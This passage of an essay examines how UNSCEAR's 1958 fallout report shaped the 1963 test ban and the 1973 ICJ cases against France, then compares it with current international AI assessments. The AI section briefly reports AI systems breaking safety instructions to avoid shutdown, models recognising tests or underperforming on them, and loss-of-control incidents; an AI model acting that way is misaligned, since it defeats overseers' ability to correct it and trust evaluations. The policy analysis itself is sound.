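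The two national studies also reached the people who made disarmament policy. Harold Stassen, who ran Eisenhower's special committee on disarmament, asked for an analysis of them on 15 June 1956, within days of their publication. On 12 July the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission sent him one that also covered an article by the geneticist Hermann Muller, "Race Poisoning by Radiation". The published American documents from the weeks before Eisenhower's offer contain no comparable request about the UN report.

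In *Political Fallout* (2020), the historian Toshihiro Higuchi argues that these studies had a large effect on the test-ban debate because they disagreed. He writes that the American and British committees were similarly reassuring about genetic damage but differed sharply over the cancer risk from strontium-90. Supporters of arms control in both countries then began to demand a suspension of tests as a precaution. If he is right, the health argument for a test ban was already part of politics two years before UNSCEAR reported.

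Holifield (1957), in *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man*, announced that a subcommittee of the US Congress would hold open hearings on fallout from 27 May to 7 June 1957. He wrote that a better understanding of fallout was essential for sound national policies and good relations with allies. The published record runs to more than 2,200 pages. Congress held more hearings in 1959, which produced the estimate of 500 "tragedies" a year.

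James Crow, a geneticist who had also served on the American academy's genetics committee, was one of the witnesses in 1957. That year he published a cheap illustrated pamphlet for the general public, *Effects of Radiation and Fallout* (Crow, 1957). He put the external dose from fallout in the United States at 0.001 to 0.006 roentgens a year, compared with at least 0.1 from natural sources, and concluded that fallout could cause only a fraction of the injury that natural radiation already caused. He also explained that most harmful mutations have mild effects, so counting only obvious hereditary diseases greatly underestimates the damage.

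Like the UN Committee, Crow took no position on whether to stop testing. He wrote that the decision depended on military, political, diplomatic and moral considerations, and that he was considering only the risk to health. The foreword to his pamphlet went further and concluded that continuing the tests put lives at risk now and in future generations. Readers of the UN report could also see a small added risk as a reason to stop testing.

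Scientists also campaigned openly. In April 1957 Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association warned publicly that strontium-90 from hydrogen bomb tests could cause bone cancer. In January 1958 Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition for an international agreement to stop tests, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from many countries. They argued that any added radiation damaged health and heredity around the world. Many more scientists signed the petition than supported the same demand in the UN Committee, which rejected it five months later. But the signatories spoke only for themselves, and governments could dismiss them. Richards (2022), in *1945–1964 WHO's Right to Health?*, describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission brushed aside doubts from outside scientists such as Pauling.

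After 1958 the most effective evidence came from local surveys. At the end of that year a citizens' committee in St Louis, Missouri, began collecting children's milk teeth to measure their strontium-90. *Science* published the first results in November 1961, and they showed that the amount had risen in children born in the early 1950s. Higuchi describes similar surveys in Minnesota and Wales, where people found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their assurances of safety lacked a sufficient scientific basis. A worldwide average dose could not have the same effect as a survey to which parents could send their children's teeth, and whose results concerned the milk that local families were drinking.

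Other sources could therefore have replaced most of the UN report's science, as Lodge had recognised. The American academy updated its own study in 1960, two years after the UN report appeared. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the update's conclusion that no facts had come to light since 1956 that called for "a drastic revision of earlier recommendations".

Soviet and American scientists both accepted the text of the UN report, as did scientists from India, Japan and Egypt. The other sources lacked this agreement across the Cold War. The American and British studies came from countries that tested weapons, and the petition came from people who wanted the tests to stop. Lodge had expected the UN's name to give the facts more weight. He doubted that people would accept some radiation for the sake of Western defence. He also doubted that pointing to the uncertainty of the estimates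 would help, since others would reply that uncertainty called for erring on the side of safety.

The Committee also gave more prominence to people the national studies had largely ignored. Lodge's list of passages likely to alarm the public began with the statement that rice eaters might get five times the marrow dose of milk drinkers. Higuchi writes that the discovery of highly contaminated rice in Japan strengthened a view of Asians as victims of the nuclear-armed West. He also writes that the United States and Britain used their greater research resources to try to steer the Committee towards a reassuring conclusion, and that Japanese and Soviet scientists were among those who stopped them.

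If UNSCEAR had not existed, another international body might not have done its work. Richards shows that radiologists had been asking the World Health Organization to take the lead since 1950, and that a WHO report of January 1954 favoured binding international rules to protect whole populations. But the United States treated the WHO's worries about fallout as a political matter outside the organisation's purpose. Much of the basic data was also secret and belonged to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The public would still have learned the facts without UNSCEAR, but probably not from a document that both the Soviet Union and the United States had signed.

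### How historians explain the treaty

How much UNSCEAR could have contributed depends partly on how much fallout mattered to the treaty at all, and historians disagree about this.

One explanation is that the treaty came mainly from fear of fallout. Burr and Montford write that this fear led to politically influential protest around the world, and that Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, strongly supported a test ban. Bensaude-Vincent, Boudia and Sato, in *Living in a Nuclear World* (2022), call contamination from the tests the first environmental issue that people recognised as global. Fear of fallout explains why governments felt they had to do something about testing, but not why the Soviet Union refused a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962 and accepted one in 1963, since fallout was no less dangerous in the earlier years.

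A second explanation is strategic. Jacobson and Stein set the treaty within a long American conflict between developing nuclear weapons and controlling them. They think the most important new reason for control was the growth of Soviet nuclear power, which left each country able to devastate the other. None of their fourteen chapter titles mentions fallout. Burr and Montford add motives from the early 1960s. Kennedy wanted to stop China from getting the bomb, or at least to isolate China, and his officials considered military action against the Chinese programme. The Soviet Union was worried that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, either on its own or through an American plan for a joint allied naval force.

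These motives explain the timing much better, but they don't explain why the powers settled for this treaty. The ban was weak as arms control. Some of Kennedy's own advisers recognised that it would not stop a country from developing a bomb through underground tests, though they "believed it was worth a try". Its signatories went on to test more often than before. The strategic purpose also depended on public feeling about fallout. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to show up China as the only country refusing to cooperate on a "highly emotional subject". That would have worked only if people in other countries already objected strongly to atmospheric tests.

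Higuchi combines the two explanations. He describes a "politics of risk", in which governments and scientists on all sides fought over how uncertain the harm was, how much of it people should accept, and what policy should follow. Over about a decade, fallout went from a local danger near test sites to a global hazard that most governments treated as unacceptable. As a result, Higuchi argues, a proposal that began as arms control became a "dual-purpose initiative" against both the arms race and pollution. *Roundtable on Toshihiro Higuchi* (Holloway, Dorsey and colleagues, 2024) discussed his work for a diplomatic history forum, three years after environmental historians held their own roundtable on it.

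The years 1961 and 1962 are hard to reconcile with this account, because both superpowers tested on a huge scale and seemed not to care about fallout. Higuchi replies that some leaders and advisers still found fallout morally objectionable, and that public distrust grew because American and British officials refused to take measures against contaminated food. He also considers technology important, because governments could stop the fallout without giving up new weapons once their scientists had learned to test underground, first in the United States and later in the Soviet Union.

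Higuchi's account seems the most convincing of the three because it explains why the treaty combined strong language about contamination with weak limits on weapons. It depends on the strategic motives to explain why the powers signed in 1963 and not earlier, and it treats UNSCEAR as one influence among many. Higuchi connects the changed understanding of fallout during the Committee's years with the decisions that led to the moratorium. For the treaty itself, he emphasises later developments, including local surveys and underground testing.

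### Existence, form and justification

The report probably had little influence on whether there was a treaty. It added to the pressure on the United States in the summer of 1958, which contributed to the moratorium and the start of the Geneva talks. But the Soviet halt and the Conference of Experts mattered more, and officials in Washington were already discussing a suspension. In 1963 the decisive changes were in relations between Moscow, Washington and Beijing. If UNSCEAR had never existed, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would most likely still have signed a ban of some kind.

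Concern about fallout moderately influenced the treaty's form. It made a ban on atmospheric tests worth having even after the powers had failed to agree on inspections, and it gave opponents of a full ban a reason to propose a partial one. UNSCEAR contributed little to this influence, because Strauss, Libby and Teller were responding to public concern before the report came out. The Committee's wording about "contamination" suited a partial ban, but nobody has shown that the negotiators drew on it.

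The report contributed most to how governments justified the treaty. By 1963, unlike in 1955, a leader could say that fallout harmed people in every country and expect no other government to deny it. UNSCEAR was one of the main reasons for this change, since the governments that had argued about the danger had all accepted its report. The effect may also have lasted. Higuchi argues that China and France came under international pressure to end their atmospheric tests because fallout had come to be seen as an unacceptable hazard. The countries that declared themselves nuclear powers after China have never tested in the atmosphere.

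The IAEA and UNEP therefore overstate UNSCEAR's contribution. UNSCEAR provided an agreed statement of one good reason for the treaty, and most of the evidence behind it was available elsewhere.

New evidence from the archives could change this assessment. The most important would be a record from between 10 and 22 August 1958 in which Eisenhower or Dulles gave the UN report as a reason for offering to suspend tests. The Eisenhower Library's guide to the president's papers, *Nuclear Testing*, lists about 60 pages of one Atomic Energy Commission file as still classified. A link between the UN drafts and Strauss's offer of 16 May would strengthen the case that UNSCEAR's work influenced the treaty's form. For 1963, the best evidence would be Soviet. If Khrushchev's papers from that June showed that he dropped his demand for a pause in underground tests because his scientists had cited the Committee's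 findings on fallout, UNSCEAR would deserve much of the credit that the IAEA and UNEP give it. If the papers contained references only to China, Germany and the new underground test sites, its share would be even smaller than it now appears.

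## How findings without recommendations serve an arms control dispute

UNSCEAR's 1958 report states findings and their uncertainty but does not tell governments what to do. Although governments in arms control disputes mostly argue about what to do, such a report can still be useful. It can give opponents the same figures to argue from, show what will follow if an activity continues or stops, and make it awkward to deny the harm. It also lets governments make the decision and take credit for it.

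### Common figures

Governments that distrust each other can dismiss each other's estimates of harm from fallout as propaganda. They then go on arguing about whether there is any harm, without having to say how much would be acceptable. Once they have all adopted the same figures, they have to argue about something else, such as how much harm to accept.

In the UN debate of December 1958, the Soviet and American delegates both argued from the Committee's report. Having a shared source made exaggeration easier to spot. Zorin attributed his 3,750,000 cases to the Committee, so other delegates could look up its estimates and see that he had left out the lower ones, which they could not have done with a number from a Soviet institute. A legal committee of Asian governments, now known as AALCO, also reprinted extracts from the Committee's work as an appendix to one of its volumes, together with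 a study of fallout in Alexandria.

The 1958 case does not show that shared figures bring governments closer to agreement. In 1959 Britain and Czechoslovakia drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence that debris was falling faster than UNSCEAR had assumed. The main obstacle to a treaty was disagreement about detecting underground tests, on which UNSCEAR had no figures.

### What happens if tests continue or stop

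Suppose scientists estimate that each further year of tests will add about 5 mrem to the average gonad dose. This is a finding, because its accuracy does not depend on what anyone wants governments to do. A government also needs this estimate to decide whether to stop testing, because it gives the difference in dose between continuing and stopping.

The Committee's scenarios of continued testing show that scientists from opposing governments can produce such estimates together. The calculations also applied to moving tests underground, which the Committee had not examined. They started from the radioactive material that tests put into the atmosphere, so they would give nearly the same dose whether a country moved its tests underground or stopped testing. The figures for an end to tests were therefore a fair guide to what the 1963 treaty could achieve if every country followed it.

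The choice of scenarios can also mislead readers, who could easily mistake the Committee's assumption (a) for current practice. There is little evidence that the treaty's negotiators used these projections.

### The cost of denial

Diplomats cannot easily call a finding false when their own government's scientist has signed it, because they would have to explain why the scientist was wrong. In the Assembly debates after August 1958, the testing powers did not argue that fallout was harmless. The report was only part of the reason, since Lodge had already urged Washington in May to stop belittling the hazards.

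Governments could avoid the subject much more easily than they could deny the harm. In November 1958, Noble avoided it for Britain by talking only about security. The Committee's finding had made denial harder, but it did not force anyone to explain why further tests were worth the harm.

### Leaving the decision and the credit to governments

In June 1958 an immediate end to tests was a Soviet demand, so a Western government that accepted it would have been giving in to an opponent. The report's passage on ending contamination came from all fifteen members of the Committee, so a government could act on it later without admitting that the other side had been right, and could present the result as its own achievement. When Kennedy announced the treaty in 1963, he listed freedom from fallout among its benefits and did not mention the Committee.

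We would expect this whether the Committee's restraint had helped him or he had never heard of the Committee. Leaders who take credit for a decision rarely record who gave them the argument. Historians may therefore underestimate the influence of such reports, but a lack of evidence is no reason to assume it was large. The available evidence supports only a modest effect on the 1963 treaty, mostly on how governments justified it.

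### Three costs

A report with many findings is easy to quote selectively. The US Atomic Energy Commission left out the sentence about nuclear explosions, while Zorin presented a benefit to health as an imperative. Because the report is public, misquotations are easy to expose, but only if someone compares them with the original. The New Zealand newspaper that printed the whole passage, with the votes, gave its readers enough to correct both versions.

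Comparing fallout with natural radiation can make the harm look trivial, because a few per cent of the natural damage sounds reassuring even if it means thousands of cases. The comparison should still be included, because it helps people judge their own risk. But governments had to decide whether to cause additional harm, so they also needed the number of cases. An assessment can give both figures together and identify which sources of radiation people can control, though an official can still quote only the percentage.

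The third drawback is that findings alone do not require anyone to act. A recommendation would not have bound governments either, and the nuclear powers let the General Assembly's deadline of 1 January 1963 pass without a ban. But governments have to accept or reject a recommendation in public, and the Committee gave up this advantage. It was probably right to do so in 1958, because the Soviet proposal lost by 10 votes to 3, and insisting on a recommendation would more likely have split the Committee than produced one.

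### Australia and New Zealand against France

A harder test of the Committee's reports came fifteen years later, when Australia and France used them against each other in a legal dispute. France, which had not signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, carried out atmospheric tests in French Polynesia every year from 1966 to 1972 except 1969. On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France at the International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between countries. Australia argued that depositing fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty. Australia and France had both belonged to UNSCEAR from the beginning and had helped write its reports.

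Australian and French scientists met in Canberra from 7 to 9 May to discuss the evidence. One section of their report, which is reprinted in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Cases*, is identical in both sides' versions. The scientists agreed that Australia's measurements were sound and largely agreed on the doses, although the French preferred somewhat lower figures for strontium-90 and caesium-137. The table gives the dose commitments for people in Australia in millirads, which are about the same as millirem for this kind of radiation.

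| | French tests | Other countries' tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, young children | 103 | 74 | 177 |
| Blood-forming cells | 12 | 83 | 95 |
| Whole body | 6 | 52 | 58 |

The scientists also agreed that nobody had observed the effects of such small doses on people, and that there might be a threshold below which radiation did no harm, but they disagreed about what to conclude. The Australians thought the only prudent course was to assume that harm was proportional to dose. Using the highest published risk figures, they calculated that past French tests could eventually cause 26 cases of thyroid cancer and 14 of leukaemia and other cancers in Australia. They added an estimate of at least 19 deaths or serious disabilities from genetic damage, nearly all in later generations.

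The French scientists replied that proportionality gave only an upper limit on the risk and that the true risk might be zero. They spread the doses over the years of testing, which gave about 15 millirads a year for the thyroid and one or a few for the rest of the body. They said natural radiation gave about 100 millirads a year and could vary by dozens within a single city. They concluded that the fallout "can in no way constitute a danger to the health of populations".

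The two delegations needed only three days to agree on most of the facts about dose, which is stronger evidence for the value of common methods than anything from 1958. This agreement did not end the dispute, because they still disagreed about how to treat an uncertain risk that one country imposed on another.

### How each government used the Committee's findings

The Government of Australia's *Request for the Indication of Interim Measures of Protection* (1973) called UNSCEAR's reports "objective statements of the scientific facts". Australia used them to show that nuclear tests were an important source of contamination and that the effects of small doses were uncertain. It used the Committee's methods to calculate doses and quoted its 1962 conclusion that a final end to tests would benefit humanity. Australia declined to reopen the scientific debate about the exact number of people the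 tests would harm. In its view, the uncertainty was itself a reason to stop the tests until the Court had decided.

Australia's difficulty was that its own radiation advisers had reported on the French tests from 1967 to 1972 and found no danger to health. They had mostly compared the radiation from each series of tests with natural radiation. The government now argued that it had to consider the total effect of all the tests, and to judge the risks "not in relative terms, but in absolute terms". New Zealand had a similar problem. Its National Radiation Laboratory wrote in a report on the 1973 tests that the fallout was not a public health hazard, and also noted that nobody had been able to demonstrate a threshold. The report is included in the International Court of Justice's *Documents Submitted to the Court After the Filing of the Memorial*.

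New Zealand's main argument was that only a compensating benefit could justify additional exposure to artificial radiation, whatever the dose, and that New Zealanders received no such benefit from French bombs (International Court of Justice, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, 1973). UNSCEAR had come close to this principle in its 1962 report, which emphasised the need to minimise or avoid all unnecessary exposure, especially of large populations. For peaceful uses of radiation, the committee wanted exposure to be consistent with the need for a procedure or its value. Australia quoted this passage, which was closer to advice than to a finding. It also cited the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a body of scientists that advises governments, which held that the risk of an exposure had to be acceptable in view of its benefits.

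France refused to take part in the case, saying that the Court had no jurisdiction over its national defence, so its arguments come from diplomatic letters. In February 1973 it told Australia that, without "ascertained damage", its tests broke no rule of international law. If Australia thought there was a legal limit on radioactive pollution, France wrote, it was hard to see what that limit was. It told New Zealand that worries about long-term effects could only be conjecture.

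In June 1974 the French president's office went further and said that the UN Committee's reports had confirmed that the tests were harmless. The Committee had found only that the doses were small. In the 1962 report that Australia quoted, the Committee considered it "prudent to assume that some genetic damage may follow any dose of radiation".

In a note to New Zealand, France added that nobody on the Committee had disputed its results. This was weaker evidence than it sounded, because other scientists could hardly have checked the results without the measurements behind them. *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* (Drozdovitch, de Vathaire and Bouville, 2021) explains that France sent UNSCEAR only summarised data for national security reasons, which damaged the credibility of its results. France declassified the original monitoring reports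 in 2013.

New Zealand's prime minister, Norman Kirk, answered on 11 June that international and national authorities widely agreed on avoiding unnecessary additions to natural radiation that brought no benefit. His reply was sound, but France had already published its claim, apparently with few consequences. This counts against the idea that denying an agreed assessment damages a government. A government that cannot call the assessment wrong may still misreport the findings.

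Later research supports France on one point. Drozdovitch and colleagues found that people outside French Polynesia received lower doses from the tests than from natural sources, and that a measurable effect on their health was very unlikely. The Australian scientists had also thought that any increase in cancer or genetic disease would be too small to detect statistically, so this finding does not refute them.

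### What the Court made of the reports

Australia and New Zealand asked the Court to stop the tests while it considered the cases. To grant this request, the Court had to consider whether further tests might irreparably damage the two countries' rights before it could give a judgment, but it did not have to find that fallout had harmed anyone.

In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), the judges of the International Court of Justice referred to UNSCEAR's reports from 1958 to 1972. They wrote that the information before them "does not exclude the possibility that damage to Australia might be shown". On 22 June 1973 the court decided by 8 votes to 6 that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory, and it made a similar order for New Zealand.

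The Court used the Committee's findings only to establish that harm was possible. The uncertainty in the reports helped the applicants at this stage, but it would probably have helped France if the case had gone further and Australia had needed to prove damage. The applicants would also have needed a legal rule against such tests, which scientific findings could not supply. Judge Petrén looked for such a rule in customary international law and found none.

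France ignored the order. In a letter to the UN, New Zealand's government reported that the crew of one of its frigates had watched an atmospheric test from about 20 miles away on 21 July. By the end of August, France had carried out five such tests.

In November the General Assembly asked UNSCEAR to update its conclusions, and the Committee held a two-day special session. It noted that recent tests had added slightly to the world's strontium-90 and caesium-137, but that the additional doses were smaller than the uncertainty in its existing estimates. It had too little time and data for a broader review. On 14 December the Assembly expressed concern about the additional fallout and deplored pollution from nuclear tests. The two bodies had divided the work as intended, with the Committee reporting the increase and the Assembly condemning it.

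The Assembly also decided to enlarge the Committee to as many as twenty members. The Committee could now send experts to a country that was near a test area or thought tests were exposing it to radiation, if that country requested and paid for the visit. This made the Committee less dependent on written reports, though it did not give the experts access to the testing country's secret data.

### How the case ended

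On 8 June 1974 France announced it would be ready to move its tests underground after that summer's series. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said on 25 July that these atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975. On 20 December the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these public statements legally bound France, even though no other country had formally accepted them.

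Since the applicants had wanted the tests to end, the Court decided there was nothing left to rule on. A case summary, *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)*, gives the vote as 9 to 6. The Court never decided whether the tests had been legal. It accepted from UNSCEAR's reports that atmospheric tests had spread measurable amounts of radioactive matter around the world, but declined to say whether the French fallout endangered Australians.

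France could therefore stop atmospheric testing without conceding anything about health or law. It attributed the change to the progress of its weapons programme and still maintained that it had broken no rule. This shows that leaving a government in charge of its own decision can be useful, but it was the Court and France's own announcements that did so here, not UNSCEAR. There is no good evidence that the Committee's findings persuaded France to stop. The findings helped Australia and New Zealand obtain an interim order, but France disobeyed it and ended atmospheric testing when it had another way to test.

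### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

The UN is preparing another scientific assessment related to nuclear weapons. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the panel will examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war from the first days to decades later. Its subjects include climate, radiation, public health, agriculture and the world economy. The panel is to produce a comprehensive report with "key conclusions" and identify where more research is needed. The page's description of the mandate does not include recommendations to governments.

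The panel's 21 experts serve in a personal capacity, whereas UNSCEAR's members represent governments, so the panel can write its conclusions without the agreement of the nuclear powers. *Ending Nuclear Weapons, Before They End Us* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ireland and New Zealand led the effort to create the panel, and that France, the United Kingdom and Russia opposed the resolution. However, those three governments will find it easier to dismiss the panel's conclusions, because they opposed the study and their official representatives will not have signed it.

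The panel also cannot measure a nuclear war as UNSCEAR measured fallout, so it has to rely more on models. Its results will depend heavily on assumptions about the number of weapons, their targets and how much would burn. Readers will need to see these assumptions, just as readers in 1958 needed to know how many tests each of the Committee's scenarios implied.

Its members may also find it hard to keep their findings separate from their own views. The panel first met on 4 and 5 September 2025 and chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor and survivor of the Nagasaki bomb, as a deputy chair. According to The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025), he told reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states "through the power of science" and that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless countries abandoned nuclear deterrence. Governments that rely on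 deterrence could quote this last remark as a reason to distrust the report.

The panel's chair, the physicist Ana María Cetto, spoke to the General Assembly's First Committee that October. On 30 April 2026 the panel consulted governments, scientists and civil society groups at UN headquarters, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The UN's calendar listed a further session in Geneva for the week of 14 September. The final report is due in 2027.

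## What the case suggests for international assessments of AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report now assess AI for the world's governments much as UNSCEAR assessed radiation. Both present findings and leave decisions to governments.

### The two assessments

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in 2025, through resolution 79/325, and appointed 40 members in February 2026 to three-year terms. They come from all five UN regional groups, with two members each from the United States and China and one from Russia. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The panel has to produce a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's work.

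In its first report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and described laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also listed questions it could not yet answer, including how AI will affect employment, how much it helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether existing AI rules work.

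The International AI Safety Report dates from a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Bengio chairs this project too. In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover only general-purpose AI and the risks from the most capable systems. They found that testing models before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised that they were being tested. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks, but most of these efforts were voluntary.

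| | UNSCEAR, 1958 | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Scientists representing 15 governments | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Over 100 experts, some nominated by governments |
| Control of the text | Government representatives | The panel's members | The chair and the writing team |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |
| Latest report | August 1958, 29 months after the first session | July 2026, about three months after the first meeting | February 2026, a year after the first edition |

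The American, Soviet and British governments had all accepted the 1958 report through their representatives, but no government has accepted either AI report in this way. The UN panel's members have promised not to take instructions from governments, and they said only that they broadly agreed with the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the safety report, but the advisers gave only technical feedback. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. This independence makes it easier to publish unwelcome findings quickly. But an American or Chinese official can also reject either report without contradicting a representative who approved it.

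### Where governments could use the findings

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its yearly report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. According to the UN's page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the first Dialogue was due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the report came out. The second is planned for May 2027 in New York.

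The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a more specific agreement on 30 November 2026. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
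- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are still aims, and no obligations have been agreed. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham wants a deal during Britain's presidency but acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

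Burnham based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to The Straits Times, the institute thought human oversight might not keep up with AI if development continued on the same course, though it was far from sure. The UN panel had published a similar warning in July. Other governments may be more persuaded by a panel with American and Chinese members than by a British institute, just as Lodge expected the UN's name to give the facts about fallout more weight. The panel's next report should also be ready about six months before the G20 summit.

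### How AI risk differs from fallout

UNSCEAR depended on the nuclear powers for data, but fallout crossed borders, so any country with a suitable laboratory could check part of what it was told by measuring strontium-90 in its own rain and milk. A government that wants to know what an unreleased AI model can do has to ask the company that built it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Outsiders can test a model after its release, though some methods of looking for hidden behaviour require access to its internal workings.

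In 1958 three governments conducted all nuclear tests, and each could stop its own by order. Advanced AI development is also concentrated, but mostly in private companies, which produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China also had about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover most advanced development, but each would have to enforce it on companies with strong commercial reasons to continue.

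Fallout harmed people through radiation, so the UN experts could express the effects of different isotopes as a dose in rem. The AI panel's list of risks includes cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes of children, the spread of false information and loss of control over AI systems. No single unit can measure all of these. AI capabilities that can cause harm can also reduce it. With the help of advanced models, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same capability to find and exploit flaws. Because fallout did nobody any good, UNSCEAR could find that ending contamination would benefit health, but there is no equally simple finding about ending AI development.

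Facts about AI also go out of date much faster than facts about fallout. Strontium-90 decays at a fixed rate, so measurements from 1956 were still useful in 1962. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

The release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is a closer parallel. Their developers cannot monitor how people use the copies or take them back, just as no government could retrieve debris from the stratosphere. Releasing such a model commits the world to whatever harm follows. But nobody can yet calculate that harm in advance the way the UN experts calculated the dose commitment from a year of tests.

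### What could replace a dose estimate

A dose estimate was useful because scientists could calculate it from the amount of testing and use it to estimate illness. An equivalent measure for AI would need to be linked both to something governments can control and to harm.

Computing power is probably the easiest quantity to measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments have used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. This resembles counting megatons exploded, because it measures the source rather than the effect. The connection between training computation and harm is also getting weaker. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, so a limit on training would miss a growing share of these improvements.

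Measurements of capability are more closely related to harm. The research group METR, for example, gives AI agents software tasks and records how long a human expert would need for the hardest ones the agents can complete. But a model's training data may have included the answers to a test, or the model may detect the test and perform below its ability. Many tests also become too easy to distinguish one strong model from another. Even a perfect test would measure only what a system can do, while the harm would also depend on who uses it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Independent capability tests are still the best starting point, provided that readers treat a low score as only weak evidence of safety.

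Incident counts measure harm or near misses directly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both keep databases of AI incidents, and EU law will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. But a total can be hard to interpret. Linford (2026) reports in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that California sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Readers cannot tell from this number how serious the other incidents were, or how many times OpenAI's agents worked without trouble.

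Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The increase could be alarming, but part of it might come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. Incident counts also give little warning of a kind of disaster that has never happened. They would be more useful if companies had to report incidents under a common definition, along with how much people used their systems.

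Projections come closest to what UNSCEAR provided. According to the UN panel's figures, METR's measure of task length doubled about every 6.6 months until October 2024 and about every 4.6 months after that. Over two years, the faster rate would multiply task length by about 37 and the slower rate by about 12. This comparison shows how much a moderate slowdown could matter. But no government caused the slower rate, and nobody knows how many people would be harmed at either level of capability.

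None of these measures can play the role for AI as a whole that radiation dose played for fallout. An assessment could do better within a single field, such as cyberattacks, by combining independent tests of what models can do with consistent records of attacks and losses. It could then estimate how losses would change if governments required particular safeguards. A single score combining the results for different fields would hide more useful information than it provided.

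### What scholars say about nuclear analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Supporters of the comparison point out that both technologies have civilian and military uses, could cause very large-scale harm, and encourage competition between great powers. Critics reply that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes too quickly for slow institutions. AI is also much harder to detect than uranium.

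Belfield answers part of this criticism by concentrating on hardware. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres and specialised chips. Many steps in making those chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each nuclear good under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield therefore proposes an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, to monitor advanced AI. The argument depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress, and Belfield acknowledges that it would be weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for large data centres.

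Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because a failed nuclear policy can be a warning. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could raise the same objection to an AI agreement that froze the current distribution of computing power, three-quarters of which is in the United States.

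In this literature, the IAEA is the most popular nuclear model for an international AI institution. Hatz also mentions proposals based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Civil Aviation Organization, but does not discuss UNSCEAR. The review may have missed work on UNSCEAR, because the search terms Hatz gives as examples do not include it.

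The General Assembly created UNSCEAR in 1955 partly because governments did not agree about the dangers of fallout. UNSCEAR deserves more attention because this history is an answer to a common objection to an "IAEA for AI". Several critics argue that governments do not agree about AI's risks as they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. UNSCEAR is a better model than the IAEA for the period before governments agree on the danger, though a much worse one for enforcing an agreement.

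### What AI assessors could take from 1958

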